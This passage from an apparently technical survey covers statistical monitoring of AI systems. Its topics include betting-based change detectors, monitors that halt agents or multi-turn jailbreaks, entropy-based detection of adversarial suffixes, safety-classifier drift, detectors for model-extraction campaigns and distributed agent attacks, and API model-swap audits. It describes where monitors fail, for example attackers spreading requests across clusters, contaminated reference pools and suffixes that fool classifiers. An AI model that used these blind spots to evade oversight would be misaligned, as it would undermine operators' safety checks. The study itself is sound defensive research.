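The monitor loses wealth on its bets while nothing is wrong, which delays detection of a later change. In the example above, wealth typically falls below 10⁻²⁷ over the first 10,000 ordinary requests. If the flag rate then doubles, wealth takes about 8,400 more requests to reach 20.

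Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, avoids most of this delay by holding money back. The gambler reserves a share 1/(t(t + 1)) of the initial wealth for a new series of bets that starts at observation t. Writing eₜ for the e-value at that observation, the total amount in play is

Mₜ = eₜ (Mₜ₋₁ + 1/(t(t + 1))).

The shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. Assuming average growth, a change after 10,000 requests now takes at most about 2,700 more requests to detect. The delay still increases with the monitor's age, but only logarithmically.

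Engineers have long used a different remedy, the CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. A CUSUM chart adds up evidence of a change and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. In terms of betting, the gambler gets a top-up to 1 whenever wealth falls below 1. The related Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds a fresh unit before every observation:

Rₜ = eₜ (Rₜ₋₁ + 1).

When the multipliers are e-values, such procedures are called e-detectors. They don't limit the total number of false alarms, because the supply of money is unlimited. Instead, as Han and Qu (2026) note in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, they control the average run length, the average time until the first false alarm. In the Shiryaev-Roberts formula, the expected value of R rises by at most 1 with each observation if nothing has changed. So if the alarm sounds only when R reaches A, the first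 false alarm takes at least A observations on average.

| Rule | Guarantee in this example | Approximate delay if the change comes after 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| One series of bets, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 8,400 requests |
| Farran's mixture of start times, threshold 20 | The same | At most 2,700 requests |
| Shiryaev-Roberts, threshold 10,000 | At least 10,000 requests on average before a false alarm | At most 1,200 requests |

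A lifetime guarantee suits an alarm that triggers a serious response and should happen at most once, such as withdrawing a model or accusing an API provider of having swapped it. An average run length suits monitoring that runs for years, where a false alarm takes an analyst an hour to handle and the monitor then restarts. The threshold should reflect the volume of traffic. A service with a million requests a day and a threshold of 10,000 could have a hundred false alarms a day. A threshold of 30 million would guarantee an average of at least 30 days before a false alarm, and in this example it raises the detection delay only to about 2,200 requests.

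Farran built the mixture for PITMonitor, which monitors calibration, meaning whether a model's stated probabilities match how often things happen. Once an outcome is known, PITMonitor computes the probability the model had given to values at or below it. If the model gave a 90 percent chance to a temperature of 20 degrees or less, and the temperature turns out to be 20, the result is 0.9. For a perfectly calibrated model, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. PITMonitor tests only whether their distribution stays the same, so a model that has always been overconfident does not trigger an alarm.

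PITMonitor ranks each new number among all the earlier ones and bets on whichever ranks have been common lately. It has to detect a change quickly, because new observations join the comparison group and gradually stop looking unusual. Farran tested it on synthetic regression data, with 2,500 observations before each change and 2,500 after. It detected changes about as often as the best of seven standard detectors, but took much longer when a change affected only part of the range of inputs. To use such a monitor on a guardrail that gives probabilities of harm, an operator would need to know whether exchanges were actually harmful, for instance by having people review a random sample.

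### Stopping a task or conversation midway

False alarms can also accumulate within a single interaction, when a monitor checks after every step whether to intervene. In this setting, the operator has the advantage of many past interactions, each of which can serve as a complete example of the data the monitor would have received.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions such as searches and calculations. A second model, the verifier, scores the agent's progress after each action. The null hypothesis is that the agent will reach a correct answer. E-valuator uses labelled examples to estimate how many times more probable the scores so far are in failed tasks than in successful ones. If this ratio were known exactly, it would be a wealth process, and raising an alarm when it reached 1/a would have the usual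 guarantee. But because of errors in the estimate, Ville's inequality may not apply.

The monitor sets its threshold from calibration data. For each successful task in the calibration set, it records the highest value the estimated ratio reached. It then chooses a threshold so that, with high probability over the choice of calibration set, at most the allowed share of successful tasks will cross it at any step. With the settings Sadhuka and colleagues used, limiting false alarms to 5 percent of successful tasks requires at least 116 successful tasks in the calibration set.

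E-valuator was tested with three agents on six datasets of mathematics problems and other questions. These are the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 40 percent.

| Rule | Successful tasks flagged | Failed tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores, taken at face value | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
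| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

Thresholding the raw scores raised false alarms at less than a third of the allowed rate, so the weak result in the last row may understate how well the method can work. The verifier on this dataset was a language model that wrote its probabilities as text. It may have produced mostly round numbers, leaving many tasks with tied scores and few useful places for a threshold.

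Stopping failed tasks early can also save computation, though the gains were modest. On the MATH dataset, E-valuator used 84 percent of the original tokens and kept 86 percent of the original accuracy. Skipping 16 percent of the problems at random would have kept almost as much accuracy. On the dataset where E-valuator did best, it kept 90 percent of the accuracy with 80 percent of the tokens.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, ask whether the estimated ratio is needed. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. To calibrate the threshold, they treat each past conversation or solution as one observation and use its lowest score, since a threshold would have set off an alarm only if that score fell below it.

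They compare the two kinds of guarantee introduced earlier for conformal p-values. Control in expectation holds on average over calibration sets, while control with high probability holds for all but a small share of them. Suppose the operator has 99 safe conversations and a 5 percent limit on false alarms. Control in expectation allows a threshold that flags up to four of them, because (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. If the operator wants 95 percent confidence that the true false alarm rate is below 5 percent, an exact binomial calculation allows a threshold that flags only one, which reduces the monitor's power.

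On mathematics problems, the fixed threshold with high-probability control caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated version of E-valuator. The version of E-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limit for one of the two models, at limits of 5 and 10 percent. The fixed-threshold monitors raised alarms earlier, typically about halfway through a solution. The timing comparison counts only the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end will look slower.

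The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of statistics. Power was close to 1 with a verifier trained to spot harm as the text appears, but it stayed below 0.8 with Llama Guard on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier for mathematics with the model's own token probabilities, which took almost no extra computation to obtain, power fell from over 0.9 to about 0.5 at a false-alarm rate near 30 percent.

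*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) controls the share of multi-turn jailbreaks that get through, rather than the rate of false alarms. It is calibrated on malicious conversations, each labelled with the turn at which the model first gives an unsafe response. After the model generates each response, but before the user sees it, Conf-Guard scores the conversation so far and halts it if the score is too low. With 99 calibration attacks and a target of 95 percent, it chooses the most lenient threshold that halts at least 95 of the 99 in time.

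The guarantee requires the new attack as a whole to be exchangeable with the calibration attacks, as it would be if both came from attackers picked at random from the same pool. The turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so an attacker may change tactics from one turn to the next. The guarantee doesn't protect harmless users from false refusals, since a rule that halted every conversation at the start would satisfy it. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem found in their experiments that the guarantee held, and that combining a jailbreak classifier with a measure of how unusual a conversation is led to fewer false refusals than using the classifier alone.

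Monitoring can be finer still. Some attacks append an adversarial suffix, a string of text that a computer has optimised to make the model comply. Older suffixes looked like gibberish, which made them easy to catch by their high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Newer ones read more fluently. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look instead at how uncertain the model is about each next token, as measured by entropy. They subtract the median entropy over the operator's fixed system prompt and divide by a measure of its spread, which gives a standardised value Zₜ for each token of the user's message. A CUSUM chart then adds these up:

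Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

If a suffix raises Z to an average of 0.5, W climbs by about 10 over 20 tokens. The last point where W was zero is an estimate of where the suffix began.

The test set for the chart had 1,012 attacks of five kinds and 1,012 benign prompts, chosen so that perplexity could not separate the two groups. On LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model, the chart had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for perplexity over the whole prompt. Almost 80 percent of the chart's alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 17 to 46 percent for detectors that measure perplexity in short windows.

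Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the threshold to maximise F1, which balances the share of attacks caught against the share of alarms that are real. This doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, and because half of the benchmark's prompts were attacks, the threshold doesn't carry over to traffic in which attacks are rare. A long enough document will also set off the alarm even if Z averages zero on benign text, because W drifts upwards by chance, roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. An operator could set the false-alarm rate by ranking each prompt's highest W among those of benign prompts of similar length.

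### Ordinary data that set off the alarm

The guarantees for a continuous stream are harder to rely on, because the stream has to be exchangeable. Han and Qu tested this assumption on forecasting models for time series such as electricity use and road traffic. The models were frozen, but an adapter corrected their forecasts as new data came in. A betting monitor tracked the forecast errors and changed how the adapter learned when it raised an alarm.

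With a 5 percent limit on false alarms, about 7 of 135 runs on clean data should have raised one. All 135 did, most of them dozens of times or more. The software was not the cause, since on artificial exchangeable data the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. E-detectors also raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000. At a threshold of 10,000, where one to five alarms per run would be normal, the Shiryaev-Roberts version raised a median of 320.

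These alarms were harmful because each one made the adapter give more weight to new data. During a brief disturbance in the weather series, repeated alarms kept that weight high. For one forecasting model, the peak error was 12 times as high as it would have been without the monitor. For the other two models, the adapter's errors grew out of control in all six runs.

A follow-up by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), *The Premise Is the Problem*, traces the causes. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes and had similar errors. In a simulation without any drift, this overlap alone raised the number of false alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 runs to 58 or 59. The adapter's learning could also cause false alarms. In another simulation, the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs while the adapter was still learning how noisy the data were, but in only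 1 to 3 when the noise estimate was fixed.

The alarm can also go off without adaptation. On the real data, the errors of the frozen models, which had no adapter, set it off in all 45 runs. Real time series have cycles and trends, so neighbouring errors resemble each other even when the model is frozen.

None of these experiments involved language models, but chatbot traffic has similar features. Prompts from one conversation are related, and usage follows the working day. An operator who tests a seven-day average every morning reuses six days of data each time. Sampling one prompt per conversation and comparing separate weeks would reduce the dependence, but it would also leave less data and slow detection. In the forecasting experiments, testing only every 96th error cut the number of clean runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11, still well above the two or so expected from a valid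 5 percent test.

Testing a monitor on shuffled data can hide this problem. Leong reports that a betting monitor for safety classifiers raised false alarms in at most 1 percent of test streams, but those streams were random draws from 500 stored scores, which made them exchangeable by construction. A better check is to run the monitor on several weeks of real traffic that the operator believes to be normal, in the original order, and count the alarms.

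### Changes that become the new normal

A monitor can stop such alarms by adjusting its own threshold. It raises the threshold a little after each alarm and lowers it by a smaller amount after each request that triggers no alarm, so the long-run alarm rate settles at a chosen level. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) shows that this rate can stay on target while the system deteriorates.

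Suppose the target alarm rate is 5 percent. Each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0095 and each request without an alarm lowers it by 0.0005, so the two balance when 5 percent of requests cause alarms. If a fault suddenly raises all scores by 0.2, the monitor produces 20 extra alarms while the threshold rises by 0.2. The alarm rate then returns to 5 percent, although the fault is still there. If scores instead creep up by 0.0001 per request, the alarm rate rises only to 6 percent and stays there however far the scores climb. A second detector could look for that small excess, but it would need its own calibration, because the alarm rate of a self-adjusting monitor fluctuates much less than the usual binomial formula predicts. In one of Atarmla's simulations, with windows of 3,200 observations, the formula overstated the fluctuation about fivefold.

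No test design can fully remove the trade-off between detecting faults and avoiding false alarms. Suppose a monitor must tolerate harmless drift of up to v per request in either direction. If a fault raises scores by 2v per request while harmless drift lowers them by v, the net rise is v, which harmless drift alone could also cause. Atarmla proves that in such a case no test can detect the fault more often than it raises false alarms.

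Adaptation in the monitored system can also hide changes. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing adaptive models with a monitor that estimates their performance, so that the operator learns when adaptation is no longer enough and the model needs retraining. An operator can also keep a frozen copy of the model for comparison. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change into their data, the adapter absorbed it within 96 steps, and an e-detector monitoring the adapter's errors raised no alarm in 45 runs. The same e-detector, applied to the frozen model's errors, raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of the 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without the change. Its threshold had no formal guarantee in that case, because the frozen model's errors were still dependent.

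## How can a shift or an attack be seen in traffic as a whole?

Suppose one in five prompts to a chatbot is normally about mathematics, but this week one in four is. The operator can detect the change by counting prompts, but not by reading any one of them, since a question about fractions looks the same in either week. Among 1,500 prompts, the operator expects about 300 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of about 15, so 375 is nearly five standard deviations too many. Among 100 prompts, 25 instead of 20 would be unremarkable. The excess grows in proportion to the number of prompts, while random variation grows only with its square root.

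The extra 75 questions might come from students before an exam or from a competitor copying the model. Either would make the null hypothesis of an unchanged distribution false. The operator has to know how much traffic changes without misuse before treating an alarm as evidence of it.

### How much ordinary prompts change

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied shift in WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. Their framework, LENS, divides the English prompts by time, type of user and region, then forms 192 pairs of training and evaluation data, such as early months with a later month, or Tokyo with California.

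For each pairing, they took 1,000 prompts from each side and computed MAUVE, which clusters text embeddings and compares how often each side's prompts fall into each cluster. A score near 1 means the two distributions are almost the same, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

They also measured whether the shift affects a model's answers. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. Each of these answered 100 prompts from the other side of each of its pairings, 57,600 in total. GPT-4o then compared the answers with those of a model trained on data that matched the prompts.

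| Difference between training and evaluation prompts | Average MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73 percent, is the share of these comparisons that the mismatched models lost, not a 73 percent drop in the quality of their answers. Time had a small effect, perhaps because the rival's training data covered the same early months as well as the later ones.

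The size of a shift also predicted the damage poorly. Prompts differed less between types of user than over time, yet the models lost twice as often when the type of user changed. Repetition may explain this. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of prompts and found that heavy users often sent variations of one template. A rival trained on those users' prompts could have learned what the template asked for. Language may explain part of the difference between regions, since one of the paper's example prompts from Paris is in French.

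The most useful result for monitoring is that MAUVE fell steadily as the gap between training and evaluation months grew. With enough data, a test of whether this month's prompts match those from six months ago would almost always raise an alarm, even without an attack.

### Drift in a classifier's scores

An operator can also monitor the scores that a safety classifier gives to prompts. Leong compares a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference, the first 100 or 200 scores in the stream. The test uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, and its null hypothesis is that both sets of scores come from the same distribution.

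Successive windows share most of their scores, so standard thresholds for this statistic don't apply. Leong instead runs the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, records the statistic's highest value in each, and sets the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. The target is a false alarm in about 3 percent of harmless streams of similar length. A longer stream would have more chances to trigger one.

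The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 shifted ones. The shifted prompts were paraphrased harmful requests, harmful requests in Singlish, long texts containing a harmful passage, known jailbreaks, or requests with adversarial suffixes. A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the shift began and the monitor raised no alarm on a separate stream of harmless prompts.

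By this measure, the monitor succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8 percent. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 shifted streams, so the 106 failures were alarms that came too early or on the harmless stream. Delays depended on the combination of classifier and shift. On paraphrased requests, the delay was 28 prompts with a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma. On adversarial suffixes, it was 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma.

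These shifts were much easier to detect than most real ones would be, because the share of harmful prompts jumped from almost zero among the reference prompts to almost 100 percent among the shifted ones. That jump would set off the alarm even if the classifier were perfectly accurate. Leong cautions that the benchmark measures how well a constructed change in scores is detected, not whether the classifier has become less accurate.

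Conversely, a classifier can fail without the monitor raising an alarm. Leong tested the monitor on 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had caused DeBERTa to score them as safe. The monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the scores looked like those of harmless prompts.

Ordinary variety in the traffic also caused false alarms. Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including chat, code and creative writing. On this mixture, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent, mainly because of the creative writing. DeBERTa had rated 62 percent of the creative prompts as unsafe, and even after Leong removed these, the scores of the rest had a different distribution from the reference. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixture lowered the false-alarm rate to 2.6 percent.

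### A repair that fails silently

After an alarm, an operator may want to keep using the classifier while someone investigates. Leong tested one way of adapting it, weighted conformal prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each prompt a set of possible labels ("safe", "unsafe" or both) and aims for 90 percent of the sets to contain the true label. It sets its threshold using labelled calibration examples, which no longer represent the traffic after a shift. The weighted version gives more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new prompts. It calculates the weights using logistic regression, a simple classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings.

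For three of the four safety classifiers, weighting the calibration examples had almost no effect, and the system gave no warning. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions and there were only a few hundred examples, so the logistic regression could separate old from new perfectly. It classified every calibration example as completely unlike the new prompts, and every weight fell to the software's minimum. Because the weights were all equal, the method was almost the same as the unweighted one. The effective sample size, a standard diagnostic, was at its maximum of 300, which would normally be a good sign.

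Before the shift to paraphrased attacks, 89 percent of Llama Guard's label sets contained the true label. After the shift, only 17.5 percent did, and reweighting raised this by 1.5 percentage points.

Leong found that compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before training the logistic regression could prevent the collapse. On known jailbreaks, this raised the share of correct label sets from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the collapse returned for both models. The improvement may be less useful than it looks, because a set that contains both labels is always correct but doesn't help the operator, and Leong didn't measure how many sets contained both. The new prompts were all harmful but the calibration examples were all harmless, so weighting those examples also couldn't show how the classifier scores harmful prompts.

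### Queries that copy a model

In a model-extraction attack, someone sends many prompts to a hosted model and trains another model on the answers. Each prompt can be ordinary, and the attacker can spread the prompts over many accounts. In 2026 Anthropic reported one such operation that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) uses MMD to look for these campaigns. The null hypothesis is that a window of 1,500 queries comes from the distribution of benign queries. The detector embeds the queries, computes MMD² between the window and each of 20 random batches from a benign reference pool, and averages the results. The threshold is the 95th percentile of MMD² between pairs of benign batches, so calibration requires no examples of attacks.

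They tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with benign ones.

| Attack queries in the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

A threshold at the 95th percentile would normally flag about 5 percent of benign windows. The actual rate was probably lower because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while each window's score is an average of 20 comparisons and so varies less. When benign traffic dilutes the attack, detection depends heavily on window size. In a test on five of the pairings, with attack queries making up 5 percent of the traffic, the detector flagged 1.2 percent of windows of 100 queries and 74.4 percent of windows of 1,500.

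The method relies on a clean reference pool. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5 percent of the pool with attack queries, the detector flagged 62.7 percent of benign windows but only 0.3 percent of windows in which 5 percent of queries were attacks. Attacks at that level matched the contaminated pool, so clean traffic looked abnormal. An operator who updates the pool to account for natural drift therefore risks adding queries from a slow attack.

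The benign windows in these experiments were also unrealistically uniform. They were random draws from a fixed dataset, such as film reviews or quiz questions, which made them exchangeable with the reference. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the MMD test on real weeks of WildChat traffic, treating each IP address as an account. The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. The test was set to a false-alarm rate of 1 percent but flagged 11.6 percent of benign windows. It caught campaigns built from a mathematics dataset 60 percent of the time and those built from a coding dataset 32 percent of the time.

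Khilar attributes much of the difficulty to coordination among ordinary users. Hundreds of students ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. An attack campaign has to stand out more than every group of benign users active that week to be noticed.

Khilar's own monitor summarises the topics of each account's queries, adjusts for the previous four weeks of traffic, and finds a group of accounts whose topics vary together. It then compares that group's score with the scores of the most coordinated groups in past weeks. The null hypothesis is that this week's most coordinated group is no more unusual than those in ordinary weeks, rather than that traffic is unchanged.

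The comparison has to use whole weeks. A permutation test that shuffles accounts between weeks would separate students working on the same homework and accounts running the same company script, making benign traffic look less coordinated than it is.

On the weeks that Khilar used for development, one version of the monitor caught 93 percent of the mathematics campaigns and 62 percent of the coding campaigns, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent. On 17 later weeks not used in the design, Khilar's approach caught campaigns of this kind in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with about 2 percent false alarms. These false-alarm rates are uncertain because windows from the same week are not independent. Khilar points out that 960 benign windows without a false alarm can't rule out a rate of 12 percent if they come from only 24 weeks. The campaigns were also unusually concentrated, with colluding accounts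 making up at least 14 percent of each window.

Even this monitor detects unusual coordination on a topic, whatever the reason. In Khilar's simulations, honest customers testing the model on a mathematics benchmark from 3 or 10 accounts set off the alarm in about 80 percent of weeks. An honest evaluator and someone copying the model may send the same questions, so the operator would need other evidence, such as payment records, to tell them apart.

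### Letting the data choose the comparison

An adaptive test first learns how the new data differ from the reference, then tests that difference, rather than using a general-purpose kernel.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, applies this approach to a language model's hidden states (its activations). The null hypothesis is that the hidden states for a batch of prompts have the same distribution as those for an attack-free reference. On a collection of jailbreaks aimed at Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

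The learned features also show what kind of attack is present. The jailbreaks formed two groups, direct requests and requests inside an elaborate scaffold, and these groups differed from benign prompts in nearly perpendicular directions. The same division appeared among benign prompts, so a week with many elaborate but harmless prompts might also set off an alarm.

A test that searches for differences will always find some, even between two samples from the same distribution. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, show how a test can allow for this. Their method, SparKer, is a general one for finding rare anomalies in data such as scientific measurements. It models the density of the new data as

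p(x) = p₀(x) e^f(x),

where p₀ is the density of the reference data and f is built from a handful of bell-shaped bumps. During training, the bumps move to places where the new data have too many or too few points. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the fitted model and the reference, much like the modified ratio that Neyman and Pearson proposed for composite hypotheses.

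Fitting the bumps makes this ratio large even when nothing has changed. SparKer therefore repeats the whole training process on many anomaly-free samples and compares the ratio from the real data with the ratios from those samples. Another reason to use few bumps is that a more flexible model would find larger chance differences in the anomaly-free samples, so a real anomaly would have to be larger to stand out. The positions of the fitted bumps show the analyst where in the data to look.

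Tests on batches must wait for enough data. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, note that small windows give noisy statistics and large windows delay detection. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, update a bet after every observation, so they don't have to choose a window. Their null hypothesis is that every item in the stream comes from the same unknown distribution, and they use a separate calibration set of only 30 items as the reference.

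Before each new item x arrives, the monitor uses the earlier items to choose a function f that it expects to be higher after a change. It then updates its wealth by a version of the Shiryaev-Roberts rule:

Rₜ = (Rₜ₋₁ + 1)(1 + λ[f(x) − m]),

where m is the average of f over the calibration set and λ is the size of the bet.

In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambiance rose from 52 to 88 percent. Let f be 1 for a review that mentions it and 0 otherwise, and let λ be 0.5. If the calibration average is exactly 0.52, each review that mentions ambiance multiplies wealth by 1.24, and any other review multiplies it by 0.74. The average multiplier is 1 before the change, and afterward wealth typically grows by about 17 percent per review.

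A calibration set of 30 will rarely give exactly 0.52. Zhou and colleagues prove control of the average run length only in the limit of large calibration sets, though 30 items were enough in their experiments. An individual operator can still draw an unlucky set. In the example, about one set in five has 13 or fewer reviews that mention ambiance. With 13 mentions, the same bet tends to increase wealth even without a change, and wealth reaches 1,000 after roughly 550 reviews or sooner. Luckier calibration sets would delay false alarms, so the average run length over all sets could still exceed the nominal 1,000.

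Zhou and colleagues compared several ways to choose f. In one, they trained a classifier on embeddings of past items. In another, a language model proposed yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. The questions led to the fastest detection on the restaurant reviews. On bird photographs in which yellow bills or white crowns became more common, an average of the two methods was fastest. The adaptive monitors generally detected changes sooner than monitors with a fixed comparison.

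The study also included notes that an AI system had drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, along with the doctors' edits. The data covered 60 days before and 60 days after a known model update. Embeddings worked better than questions on these notes, probably because the update had changed the notes' overall structure. But the questions helped the hospital's AI team understand better what had happened. After the update, doctors less often had to reorganise a note or delete unnecessary text, so the change that set off the alarm was an improvement. Zhou and colleagues caution that such questions may describe something that merely accompanies the real cause.

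### Finding who caused the alarm

A batch alarm does not identify the request or user that caused it. If attackers send 5 percent of the 1,500 queries in a window, there are 75 attack queries among 1,425 innocent ones, and MMD gives a single number for all of them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treated detecting a shift and finding the responsible samples as separate goals.

Even a complete description of the shift may not show which questions caused it. In the example at the start of this section, the chatbot received 375 questions about mathematics instead of the usual 300. If the extra 75 look like the rest, a mathematics question picked at random has a one in five chance of being one of them. Blocking everyone who asked about mathematics would mostly affect ordinary users.

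Patterns across accounts can narrow the search for a campaign's accounts. When Khilar's monitor raised an alarm, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts in the flagged group belonged to the campaign, but the group contained only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. An operator who already knows some of the campaign's accounts from other evidence can find more of them. Starting from 30 percent of the accounts, Khilar recovered 96 to 100 percent by looking for accounts with related queries, but assumed in this test that the campaign's size was known.

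Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group related requests to catch attackers who divide a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks and give each one to an AI agent through a different account. Their monitor scores how suspicious each request is, then embeds it and assigns it to a cluster of similar requests from any account. If the request is fairly suspicious, or if enough suspicious requests have accumulated in the cluster, a language model reads it together with the most suspicious requests in the cluster and decides whether to refuse the new request.

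The implicit null hypothesis is that the related requests don't belong to one harmful campaign. Brown and colleagues tuned the thresholds on held-out data and offer no guarantee, so this is not a hypothesis test with a stated error rate. The batch size isn't fixed either, because the evidence is whatever has accumulated in the cluster.

A test of the monitor used 50 simulated attacks hidden among real coding and web-browsing conversations. With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the monitor stopped at least one harmful request in 81 to 87 percent of attacks and refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of benign conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent.

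With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the grouped monitor caught 66 percent of the harmful conversations and the separate monitor caught 55 percent, both with false alarms in about 1.5 percent of benign conversations. Grouping added little delay for about 99 percent of requests, because the language model reviewed only a small share of them. It also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, since people often tried variations of the same prompt from different accounts. However, attackers who knew about the clusters could sometimes spread their requests across several clusters by changing file names or vocabulary.

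The grouped monitor flags individual requests, so the operator knows which ones to block. But each false alarm interrupts a user's benign conversation. At the 100-to-1 ratio, a stream with 272 harmful conversations would contain 27,200 benign ones, and a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent would interrupt about 400 of them.

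## How can an outsider tell that the model behind an API has changed?

A customer of a hosted model can't inspect it, so any evidence of a change has to come from its replies. A provider can save money by serving a quantized version, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, or by sending some requests to a smaller model. Changes also happen by accident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recount that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

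To test for a change, an auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) and to a trusted reference. The reference may be a local copy of an open model, the developer's own API, or the same endpoint a month earlier. P(y|x) is the probability that the reference answers prompt x with y, and Q(y|x) is the endpoint's probability. The null hypothesis is that P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every prompt the auditor uses.

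### Counting matching words

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, is an MMD test whose kernel, k(y, y′), counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The kernel is related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ.

Suppose we ask for the weather in three words, treat each word as one token, and collect three answers from each side.

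| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| sunny and warm | sunny but cold |
| sunny and dry | cloudy but cold |
| cloudy and warm | sunny but dry |

The three pairs of reference answers match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 5/3. The endpoint's answers have the same average. The nine pairs with one answer from each side have 6 matches in total, an average of 2/3. So the estimate is

MMD² = 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 2.

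An exact-match kernel would give 0 here.

There are 20 ways to split six answers into a first and a second group of three. The real split gives the largest value, 2, and so does swapping its two groups. The next largest value is 8/9. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, and the test could not reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level with any set of six answers.

Gao and colleagues tested whether MMD could distinguish five open models from altered versions, some quantized and some with a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. For each comparison, they used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each version. The median power was 77.4 percent at the 5 percent significance level, but the test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

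An audit in the summer of 2024 tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Both 16-bit and 32-bit weights were acceptable, so the null hypothesis was composite. The auditors ran one test against each version and rejected the null only if both tests rejected. If an endpoint serves either version, the test against that version rejects with probability at most α, so the probability that both reject is also at most α. The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, and each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

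The MMD test compares answers position by position, which makes it sensitive to trivial changes in format. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that a Hugging Face endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. The test rejected that endpoint every time, but 21 percent of the time after they put the space back.

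### Weights, log-probabilities or text

The tests an auditor can run depend on the access available. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared methods that use only the text with methods that also need the model's weights or log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave a token, and some APIs return it with the text.

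| Method | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to recognise a model's style | Text from the endpoint and from candidate models | About 50% accuracy at telling quantized models from the originals, the same as guessing |
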